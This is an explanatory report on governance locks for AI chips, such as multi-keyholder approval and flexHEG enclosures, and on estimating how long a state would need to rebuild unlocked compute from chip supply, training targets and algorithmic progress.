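# How long a state would need to replace locked AI chips with unlocked ones

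## Locked AI chips and what it means to replace them

An AI chip is a processor designed to do many of a modern AI model's multiplications and additions at once. Developers train and run their largest models on clusters of thousands of these chips, wired together to share one job. The processing capacity used to train and run AI models, usually called compute, interests people who want to govern AI because it is physical. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives three reasons for this interest: large training runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, sellers can withhold the chips, and the number of operations is a rough measure of what the finished model can do.

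Some proposals would control AI chips with a governance lock, a mechanism in or around the chip that limits what it can do unless its holder meets set conditions or gets set approvals. A chip is locked if it has a working lock and unlocked otherwise. A keyholder is a party that must approve certain work before a locked chip will run it. The most ambitious proposals have several keyholders, mostly governments, so that none of them can use a large cluster alone.

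A state that wanted to escape such an arrangement could try to assemble the same compute from unlocked chips. Its rebuild time is the time from the decision to start until it runs a stated amount of unlocked compute. The lock gives the other keyholders little more than a warning if rebuilding takes a few months, but is nearly binding if it takes ten years. As of April 2026, Ansari had found no prototype of a lock with several keyholders, so every rebuild time is an estimate of what a state could do if such locks existed and covered most of the world's good chips.

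### The parts of a chip, and a unit for counting them

An AI chip is an assembly of several parts. One or more logic dies (a die is a single piece of processed silicon) do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to them supply data fast enough to keep them busy. A manufacturing step called packaging joins the logic dies and memory into one working component. A country with plenty of logic dies can still produce few AI chips if it lacks memory or packaging lines.

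A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology. Nodes are named in nanometers, such as 7 nm or 3 nm, but these names no longer match the size of any part of the circuit. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area and usually more computation for the same electricity. Yield is the share of manufactured dies or packages that work. Suppose a chip needs one logic die and a factory makes 100 of them. If 60 of the dies work, and 90% of the packages built from them work, the result is 54 working chips.

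AI chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the on-paper performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022 and performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. A hundred thousand chips, each with 40% of that rating, equal 40,000 H100e. The unit somewhat overstates what weak hardware can do, because slower memory, worse networking or immature software can greatly reduce a cluster's useful work without lowering its rating.

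### How the proposed locks work

The simplest lock is a license that expires. James Petrie has published a circuit design for one, which Ansari describes in detail. Thousands of small security blocks are spread across the die, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs to work. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and only a new cryptographic signature from the licensor can replenish it. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its piece of logic and the chip becomes useless. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari thinks that budget looks tight once each block also has defenses against electrical snooping and glitching. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, have described a milder version that reduces a chip to 1% of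 its performance when its license expires.

Other locks would restrict only large jobs. A workload limit counts a job's floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training) and, at a threshold, either stops the job or requires a license to continue. The H100 already has counters that could provide this count, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them.

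Chips training one model together must constantly exchange results, so a lock can limit cluster size by slowing communication between chips. In a scheme that RAND researchers call the fixed set, a chip communicates at full speed only with a preauthorized group of other chips, and slowly with everything else. One proposal caps communication outside the group at 1 gigabyte a second. But training methods keep getting better at coping with slow links. Ansari cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. A lock that relies on slow links alone therefore looks fragile, although those models are small by the standard of the frontier (the largest runs, clusters and most capable models at a given date) and it is unclear whether the technique can keep up with it.

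The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, combines most of these functions in one design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed it from a concept by David "davidad" Dalrymple, one of the co-authors. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, all its memory and a second, general-purpose processor called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can access all the data and instructions that pass in either direction. It can encrypt and sign what leaves the enclosure and exchange signed messages with the guarantee processors of other chips. This lets a whole cluster produce a statement such as "this model took less than a given number of FLOP to train" without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model.

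If someone tries to open the enclosure, a detection system wipes the secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. This system is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The flexHEG described so far only verifies. It becomes a lock when its firmware also enforces rules, and anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states can write those rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor might block the chip unless it receives regular firmware updates, for example every three months. A state that broke with the other keyholders and could no longer get updates would then lose the use of its locked chips within one interval. After that, it would have only the unlocked compute it had gathered. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant of the design is feasible, though they concede that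 early versions may have to compromise on security. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic passes through a second processor.

### Why anyone would split control

A lock with one keyholder gives that keyholder a great deal of power. If the United States could switch off chips anywhere in the world, every country that imports them would depend on its goodwill. Ansari considers this political objection, rather than the engineering, the main obstacle to remote disablement. Governments could also abuse this power at home. In a 2024 survey of ways to govern AI through compute, Girish Sastry and colleagues warned that corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse the tools the survey describes.

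Petrie and colleagues approach the problem as one of international security. AI might speed up AI research, and a state with a modest lead might then pull far ahead of its rivals. Rivals who expected that could decide to attack first. Petrie and colleagues suggest that, if milder measures fail to calm the situation, chips could require several states' approval before a large new training run.

Ansari traces the mechanism to three sources. Sastry and colleagues proposed multisignature cryptography, in which a training run executes only after all the required parties have signed it. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, likewise wanted every party to approve large runs before they begin. Petrie and colleagues would accept approval from either all or a majority of a defined set of governments. The choice matters to any state thinking of leaving, because a single hostile keyholder could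 block its training runs under a unanimity rule, while blocking them under majority rule would take a coalition. Ansari compares the idea to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons and lists unsolved problems, including what happens when a keyholder doesn't respond. Treating silence as refusal would let a keyholder veto a run by doing nothing, while treating it as approval would let a state get its run approved by cutting off the other party's communications.

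### What exists in December 2026

Ansari sorted 20 hardware-level mechanisms into four grades. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if working prototypes or production systems exist, and "near-term" if only engineering work remains. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is an idea without a clear way to build it. The grades are based on published work, so they don't account for secret projects inside chip companies. Ansari graded the mechanisms closest to a lock as follows.

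| Mechanism | What it would do | Ansari's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks by software | Estimate where a chip is from signal delays | Near-term |
| Metering on the chip | Count or cap the operations a chip performs | Requires R&D |
| flexHEG claims | Prove facts about a training run without exposing it | Requires R&D |
| Hardware off-switches | Halt a chip when its license runs out | Requires R&D |
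| Remote disablement | Let an authority slow or stop chips from afar | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Networking limits on the chip | Keep chips from forming large clusters | Speculative |
| Approval by several parties | Hold back a large run until the required parties sign | Speculative |

The tools that Ansari rates as deployable today are mostly administrative, such as export controls, cloud companies' billing records and physical inspections. Developing the on-chip mechanisms would take years, and spreading them through the world's stock of chips would take several more.

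American legislation is further along, but its aim is narrower. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a congressman, planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent them from booting up without a proper license. The license requirement would have been a true governance lock, with the US government as its only keyholder. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, is mainly about tracking. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether somebody has illegally diverted them. Periodic on-site audits would count, so a chip could satisfy the requirement and still run anything its holder liked.

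Even tracking has been contentious. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

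In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the bill and two others to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defense bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed all three (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), his was the last approval the sponsors needed. As of December 4, Congress had not released the final defense package, and none of the three was law.

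On November 30, Nvidia announced on its own initiative that neoclouds outside the United States (newer companies that rent out AI chips) must use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). No signal travels faster than light, so a fast reply proves that a chip is near the server that queried it. But light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay on a round trip makes the chip's distance uncertain by about 20 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports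 that CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the same figure as the method's best accuracy. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Fleet Intelligence can help to show that a chip has gone missing, but location reports alone do not stop the chip from working.

### Four routes to unlocked compute

A state could replace locked chips in four ways. It could gather the unlocked chips already on its territory, including those that predate the locks. It could buy more abroad, legally or through smugglers. It could seize locked chips and try to make them usable, though success would depend on how well the locks withstood attacks by government laboratories. It could also manufacture its own unlocked chips.

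The routes differ in how soon they can supply chips. Chips already in the country are available almost at once, but their number is fixed. Domestic production is not limited in this way, but it is the slowest to start because it needs logic dies, HBM and packaging together. A realistic program would use several routes in parallel and would also need data centers with enough power to run the chips.

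### China as a comparison, and its limits

No state has ever tried to replace AI chips under a multi-keyholder lock with unlocked ones. The nearest real case is China, which has faced American controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022. It has had to seek compute through most of the routes that a state with locked chips would use, and it has a large industry and strong state backing. The case also suggests how a lock could lead a state to do the rebuilding that the lock was meant to prevent. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while lax ones encourage evasion.

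But China's situation differs from a locked-out state's in three main ways. First, the controls denied China new chips and tools but did not stop its existing clusters. Chinese companies could go on training models, keep their engineers in practice and earn money while domestic production grew. A state whose keyholders withheld approval might lose its best machines for large training runs within weeks or months. It would start from a worse position than China did, though probably with more urgency, so this difference does not clearly lengthen or shorten the estimate.

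China could also still buy a lot of chips and chipmaking equipment legally. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from sales of less-advanced chips there in its latest quarter, Faisal reports, and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuits onto silicon, expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. Chinese firms have also used advanced chips in foreign data centers over the internet. A state whose suppliers cut it off completely could therefore probably not move as fast as China has. The three bills before Congress would bring China closer to a complete cutoff by barring sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, restricting remote access and tightening the rules on equipment.

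Finally, apart from the smuggling, China did most of this in the open. It made no secret of wanting to end its dependence on foreign chips, and its companies could recruit staff, order equipment and sell products under their own names. A state trying to hide a rebuild from the other keyholders would have to give up or disguise some of these activities, and either would slow the rebuild.

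## How much compute the state must rebuild

How long a rebuild takes depends on how much compute the state wants to replace. The usual target is "frontier compute", which could mean at least four things. The state might want enough chips to train a model as good as today's best. It might want a fixed share, such as a tenth, of frontier compute at the time the rebuild finishes. It might want full parity with its rivals. Or it might already have the weights of a good model (the learned numbers that make up the model) and want only to run it for its army, ministries and scientists. The largest of these targets is more than a hundred times the smallest, so the choice of target usually affects the estimate more than anything else.

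### Chips for one training run

To count the chips for a training run, divide the operations the run needs by the operations one chip can contribute:

chips needed = training operations / (operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds)

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful work. Chips lose the rest while waiting for data, other chips or repairs. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes 40% utilization and a 100-day run, which are reasonable defaults for a well-run cluster.

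A training run of 5×10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 146,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilization. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and hardware, gives roughly that many operations for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), and listed no larger known run as of September 2026. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so at 40% utilization one chip performs about 3.4×10<sup>21</sup> operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

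Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or 102,500 H100s running for 100 days, which allows a rough check. The two figures agree only if the chips averaged 57% of their 16-bit rating, which would be very good, or if xAI did some of the work at lower precision. Both estimates rest on vague public statements by xAI, so a gap of this size isn't surprising.

Newer models have overtaken Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, so a state that wants to match the best model of December 2026 should probably plan for a bigger training run. Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. Seventeen months of growth at that rate would raise 5×10<sup>26</sup> operations to about 5×10<sup>27</sup>, for which the formula gives about 1.5 million H100s. This figure is extrapolated from a trend,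 not measured from a particular model. Clusters of nearly that size exist. Epoch AI projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would reach about 1.1 million H100e in July 2026, and in November it still ranked the site as the world's largest AI data center. Even the most modest training target is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten, because nobody outside the labs knows how much compute the newest models took.

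The state can reduce the number of chips it needs by training at lower precision or for longer. An H100 runs twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so a developer that can train entirely in 8-bit needs about 73,000 chips for the Grok 4 run. Doubling the run to 200 days has the same effect. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, though runs may stop getting longer around 2027. Past some length, a developer does better to start later with better chips and methods. A state short of chips might accept a longer run than a company would, but it would get its model later.

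### Experiments and reinforcement learning

A developer with exactly enough chips for one training run would have to get everything right the first time. Developers spend most of their research and development compute on other things, such as smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese companies, much smaller than OpenAI, that disclosed their spending when they went public.

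These shares measure spending rather than operations. That suits a count of chips, because spending covers chips that sit idle after a failed job, and the developer still needs those chips. The Grok 4 run, at 146,000 chips for 100 days, comes to 14.6 million chip-days. If that were 22.6% of a year's research compute, the developer would need about 177,000 chips running all year. At OpenAI's share of 9.6%, it would need about 417,000.

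A state that follows the frontier might need fewer experiments, because it can learn from others what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question. They also note that MiniMax had help. Anthropic disclosed that the company had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, presumably to train on. A state that had just broken with the other keyholders might have more trouble getting such access.

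Experiments also take time, which more chips can reduce but not eliminate. Berg and Ho point out that a large jump in scale usually needs smaller trial runs first, and suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, also complicates the formula. Much of the work is generating the attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume that utilization in this phase is no more than about 20%, and possibly far less. Suppose a fifth of a run's operations are reinforcement learning at 10% utilization and the rest are ordinary training at 40%. Average utilization falls to 25%, and the number of chips in the Grok 4 example rises from 146,000 to 234,000. For a modern model, it is therefore better to calculate the phases separately.

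### Fixed targets and moving ones

A fixed target gets easier to reach over time. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.1×10<sup>25</sup> operations and, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, about 25,000 of the chips then available. By the formula, about 6,100 H100s could do the same run in 100 days. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 the largest data center could do more than 20 such runs a month. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, by several-fold a year according to a very uncertain estimate by Epoch AI.

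The world's supply of chips is also growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The total stock is less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts total sales at more than 15 million H100e by the start of 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) equates 660,000 H100e with roughly 3% of the world stock at the end of 2025, which implies a stock of about 22 million. If the stock was 22 million H100e, the 146,000 chips in the example were about 0.7% of the world's compute. Their share will fall to about 0.1% by the end of 2027 if the stock grows as fast as the quarterly additions.

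Growth in the world's stock of AI chips helps a locked-out state only if it can get new chips without locks. If most new chips are locked, the total stock could multiply while the unlocked stock barely grows.

A target set as a share of the frontier grows while the state builds. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a run the size of today's largest will be a fifth the size of the largest in a year and less than 1% in three years. At that rate, a state that can manage only a tenth of the compute of the frontier run is about 17 months behind. The largest single data center has been growing more slowly than training compute, doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year.

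An invented example shows how much the choice of target matters. Suppose a state starts with 50,000 unlocked H100e and quadruples its stock every year, which would be very fast. It would reach the 146,000 H100e needed for the Grok 4 run in about nine months. Reaching a quarter of the capacity of the world's largest data center would take more than eight and a half years, because that capacity starts at Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100e and grows almost as fast as the state's stock. If the stock only tripled each year, the state would need about a year to reach the Grok 4 figure and would never reach the quarter share.

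The right kind of target depends on what the other keyholders fear. If they fear a particular capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, a fixed amount of compute may be enough to produce it, and the rebuild should get easier every year. If they fear that the state will overtake them, only its position relative to theirs matters. CSIS, a Washington think tank, takes a position on China roughly between these. It argues that China needs only enough compute in one place for at least one lab to match American capabilities, not parity in total compute. But that threshold rises too, and CSIS expects a mix of chips from many sources to fail once a single frontier model requires millions of them.

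All these growth rates come from a world without governance locks. An agreement that required several states to approve large training runs might slow the growth of frontier compute for everyone, making it easier for a departing state to rebuild a given share of that compute. This advantage could disappear quickly if the remaining keyholders responded to the state's departure by approving each other's largest runs.

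### Parity with whom?

Parity is the largest target and the vaguest, since a state could try to match one company, one building or a whole country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined. The table lists some of those estimates with other things a state might want to match. Its American total assumes that the United States has 72% of a world stock of 22 million H100e, because 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

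| What the state would match | Compute in H100e |
|---|---|
| SpaceXAI, end of 2025 | 0.6 million |
| Largest single data center, mid-2026 (projected) | 1.1 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million |
| Five leading developers together, end of 2025 | 6.1 million |
| All AI chips in the United States, end of 2025 | About 16 million |
| A pooled American national project, end of 2027 (projected) | 27 million |

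The company figures are uncertain. OpenAI's 90% interval, for example, runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and another year like that would have taken it to about 7 million H100e by the end of 2026.

The national project in the last row is Berg and Ho's projection of what the United States could gather if it consolidated most of its companies' compute. They think it could support a run of about 2×10<sup>29</sup> operations, 400 times Grok 4's. Pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times more compute than it would otherwise have. A state rebuilding its compute would probably pool its chips from the start, so it could match a leading American company with much less compute than the United States has in total. It would lose that advantage if its rivals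 also pooled their chips.

### Running a model the state already has

Running a finished model, which developers call inference, can take very little compute or a great deal. At minimum, the state needs enough memory to hold one copy of the model. A hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so 25 chips could just hold the weights, and perhaps 50 would leave reasonable room for the data the model generates as it runs. Any state with a modest stock of unlocked chips could run one copy almost immediately.

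Running the model at scale takes far more compute. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about equally between research and inference, according to Epoch AI, and the inference half served around a billion users. Half of its fleet at the end of the year is about 870,000 H100e, or nearly 900 for every million users. At that rate, a government could serve a million officials with a small data center. But the average chatbot user uses little compute, and agents that work all day could easily need a hundred times as much, or close to 90,000 H100e for the same million people.

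Governance locks constrain a state less if it has a stolen or openly published model. The state skips the training run and most of the experiments, and it can spread its chips over many buildings because separate copies of a model don't need to communicate constantly. If the lock restricts only large training jobs, the state may not need to rebuild anything, since its locked chips would still run the model. If the chips also needed a license that expires, they would stop running the model once the license lapsed.

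### What H100e leaves out

These estimates treat every H100e as equal. That is a poor assumption for inference, which is usually limited by how fast a chip can read its memory. Nvidia's H200, for example, has the same logic die as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it is better at running models even though the two chips count equally in H100e (*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, 2025, from the American think tank IFP). Epoch AI has an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as compute. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). A state that relied on older unlocked chips would therefore probably get less inference out of each H100e than its rivals.

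The rating also depends on the precision used to calculate it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* compares chips by their 8-bit speed, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second for an H100, while the formula above used the 16-bit figure. The choice matters only for chips that speed up by a different factor than the H100 does at lower precision. IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. The range comes entirely from whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips are counted at their 8-bit or 4-bit speed.

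Weak chips make training harder mainly because their utilization is low. The H800, an Nvidia chip widely used in China, matches the H100's rated speed but has slower memory and slower links to other chips. Denain and Wu therefore assumed only 15–35% utilization for ordinary training on it. At 25%, the Grok 4 run needs 234,000 H800s instead of 146,000 H100s, although each chip counts as one H100e. Chinese chips may be worse still. IFP describes Huawei's as less reliable than American ones, with software that malfunctions easily and is hard to fix, especially in large clusters.

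A rebuilding state would probably end up with a mixture of these chips, and should discount each type separately before adding them up. For example, 100,000 H100e of good chips at 40% utilization and 100,000 H100e of poor chips at 20% do as much training work as 150,000 H100e of good chips. That total is too high if the two types can't share a job efficiently, in which case the state might do better to train on the good chips and use the poor ones for experiments and inference.

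## How better algorithms shrink the amount needed

A state can also manage with fewer chips if the training run takes fewer operations, and that number falls as training methods improve. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of AI performance. Researchers usually describe its growth by a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for the same performance falls by half. If the halving time is h months, the requirement after t months is

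compute needed = starting amount × 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

The Grok 4 run needs 146,000 H100s for 100 days. Two years later, reaching the same performance in 100 days would take about 18,000 H100s if the compute needed halves every 8 months (three halvings), or about 58,000 if it halves every 18 months (one and a third halvings).

Better algorithms start reducing the number of chips needed to match a model when that model comes out, not when a state decides to rebuild. Grok 4 came out 17 months before December 2026, so by then a state with all the best current methods might need only 33,000 to 76,000 H100s. However fast those methods improve, the state might not have them.

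### How researchers measure the rate

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. They fitted an equation in which a model predicts text better as its size and training data grow, and each parameter and each word of data also counts for more every year. From that yearly increase, they calculated a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over two years, that interval alone means the Grok 4 example could require anywhere from about 5,000 to 45,000 H100s.

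Ho and colleagues measured a total gain of about 22,000-fold but didn't show which inventions produced it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify them by training small models with and without particular improvements. Most improvements saved less than half the compute on their own. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models), reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

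The missing gains seem to appear only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with the LSTM, the design they replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extrapolate that the gap was 352-fold at the scale of 2023 training runs. A better way of dividing compute between model size and training data reduced the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7 at that scale. These two changes account for 88% of the halvings they could reconstruct. They estimate an overall improvement of 2.1-fold a year, slower than the 2.8-fold that Epoch AI's estimate implies. But their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures rest on a very long extrapolation.

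If they are right, the historical rate is a poor guide to what a state can expect. Everyone already uses transformers, and a developer can switch to them only once. Some of what looks like steady progress may be developers getting more out of an old invention as they buy more chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, describes an imaginary world in which nobody invents anything after the transformer but training runs keep growing, and argues that Epoch AI's method would still show progress there.

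Some of the gains from better algorithms shrink as training runs get smaller, so a state that uses those algorithms to train with less compute would lose part of the benefit. The loss is probably modest for a large state. An eightfold reduction in compute would bring the Grok 4 run down to about 6×10<sup>25</sup> operations, still thousands of times the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. The loss would matter much more to a state that could manage only a tiny run.

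Companies may overstate the rate for a similar reason. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they compare the compute used to train this year's model with the compute that last year's methods would have needed to match it. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 3×10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the old methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> to match it, a gain of about 3.3-fold. Running the new methods at last year's scale of 10<sup>25</sup> might show a gain of only 2.5-fold. The smaller gain is the relevant one for a state whose supply of chips isn't growing.

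### Better data and cheaper copies

A lot of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and tested the models on fairly easy questions. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut the compute needed about 44-fold in six years, halving it every 13 months. Patel and Han suspect that filtering data helps large models less, because large models have enough capacity to learn from poor text along with the good. They also think the main benefit of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which a measure of compute saved doesn't capture.

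A comparison of costs gives a similar answer. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a program called nanochat matched it seven years later for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes about 6-fold of this 600-fold drop to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100-fold saving gives a halving time of just under 13 months.

The same essay warns against counting an improvement twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilization drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then restore it. They may report a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, though utilization has only returned to 60%. The chip formula already includes utilization and numerical precision, so an estimate of rebuild time should exclude gains in either from the halving time.

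Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a slower rate of about 1.6-fold a year when model size and data are held fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much faster rate of 16- to 60-fold a year. That estimate is based on a line through the models of 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and it includes gains from later stages of training. The table applies each rate to the Grok 4 example.

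| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Halving time | H100s needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 18 months | 57,000 |
| Patel and Han, data and recipes | 1.9-fold | 13 months | 41,000 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 33,000 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 18,000 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2–3 months | 40–570 |

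The last row is hard to believe as a forecast, because nobody has shown a way to train a model like Grok 4 on forty H100s in 100 days. The high rate may still describe what happened between 2023 and 2025, when developers had just learned to train models to reason and small models could learn from the outputs of large ones. These small models look extremely efficient because their compute figures leave out the compute used for the large models they learned from.

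### The acceleration of 2026

All these measurements stop by 2025, and progress at the leading companies has sped up since. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, hoping that companies would agree on shared limits. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen.

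Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyzed the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The data cover 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

This does not mean that the halving time is now a seventh of what it was, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute, and OpenAI hasn't said how much compute went into each model. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research along with a lot more compute. That would produce a sharp bend in the curve even if researchers had been finding improvements at a constant rate. *OpenAI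 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, also reports a concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, but calls this unlikely.

Pretraining loss also does not reflect a large part of progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved capability about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, but made each use of the model much more expensive.

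METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and they tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models.

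If the doubling is real, comes entirely from better algorithms and lasts, a halving time of 8 months would become 4, and the Grok 4 example would need about 2,300 H100s after two years. But those would be Anthropic's gains, and the state would have to get hold of them. For a state that relies on published methods, a halving time of 8 to 18 months seems reasonable. A state with good access to the leading models or their developers' secrets could have a considerably shorter one.

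### How the gains reach the state

A state can get large algorithmic gains from published work. Patel and Han used only public recipes and datasets, so anyone with an internet connection could have achieved the whole 44-fold gain. The newest methods are harder to get. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it contained information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

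If improvements take d months to reach the state, it needs 2<sup>d/h</sup> times as much compute as the leaders for the same performance, where h is the number of months it takes for the compute required for a given performance to halve. A one-year delay multiplies the requirement by 2.8 if this halving time is 8 months and by 1.6 if it is 18 months. Delay therefore raises the requirement most when progress is fast, which is also when companies have the most reason to keep their improvements secret.

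A state can download an openly published model and use its own chips to train it further, without repeating the computation that someone else already paid for. It keeps whatever it has downloaded, but it can't count on new releases, especially if the remaining keyholders agree to restrict them.

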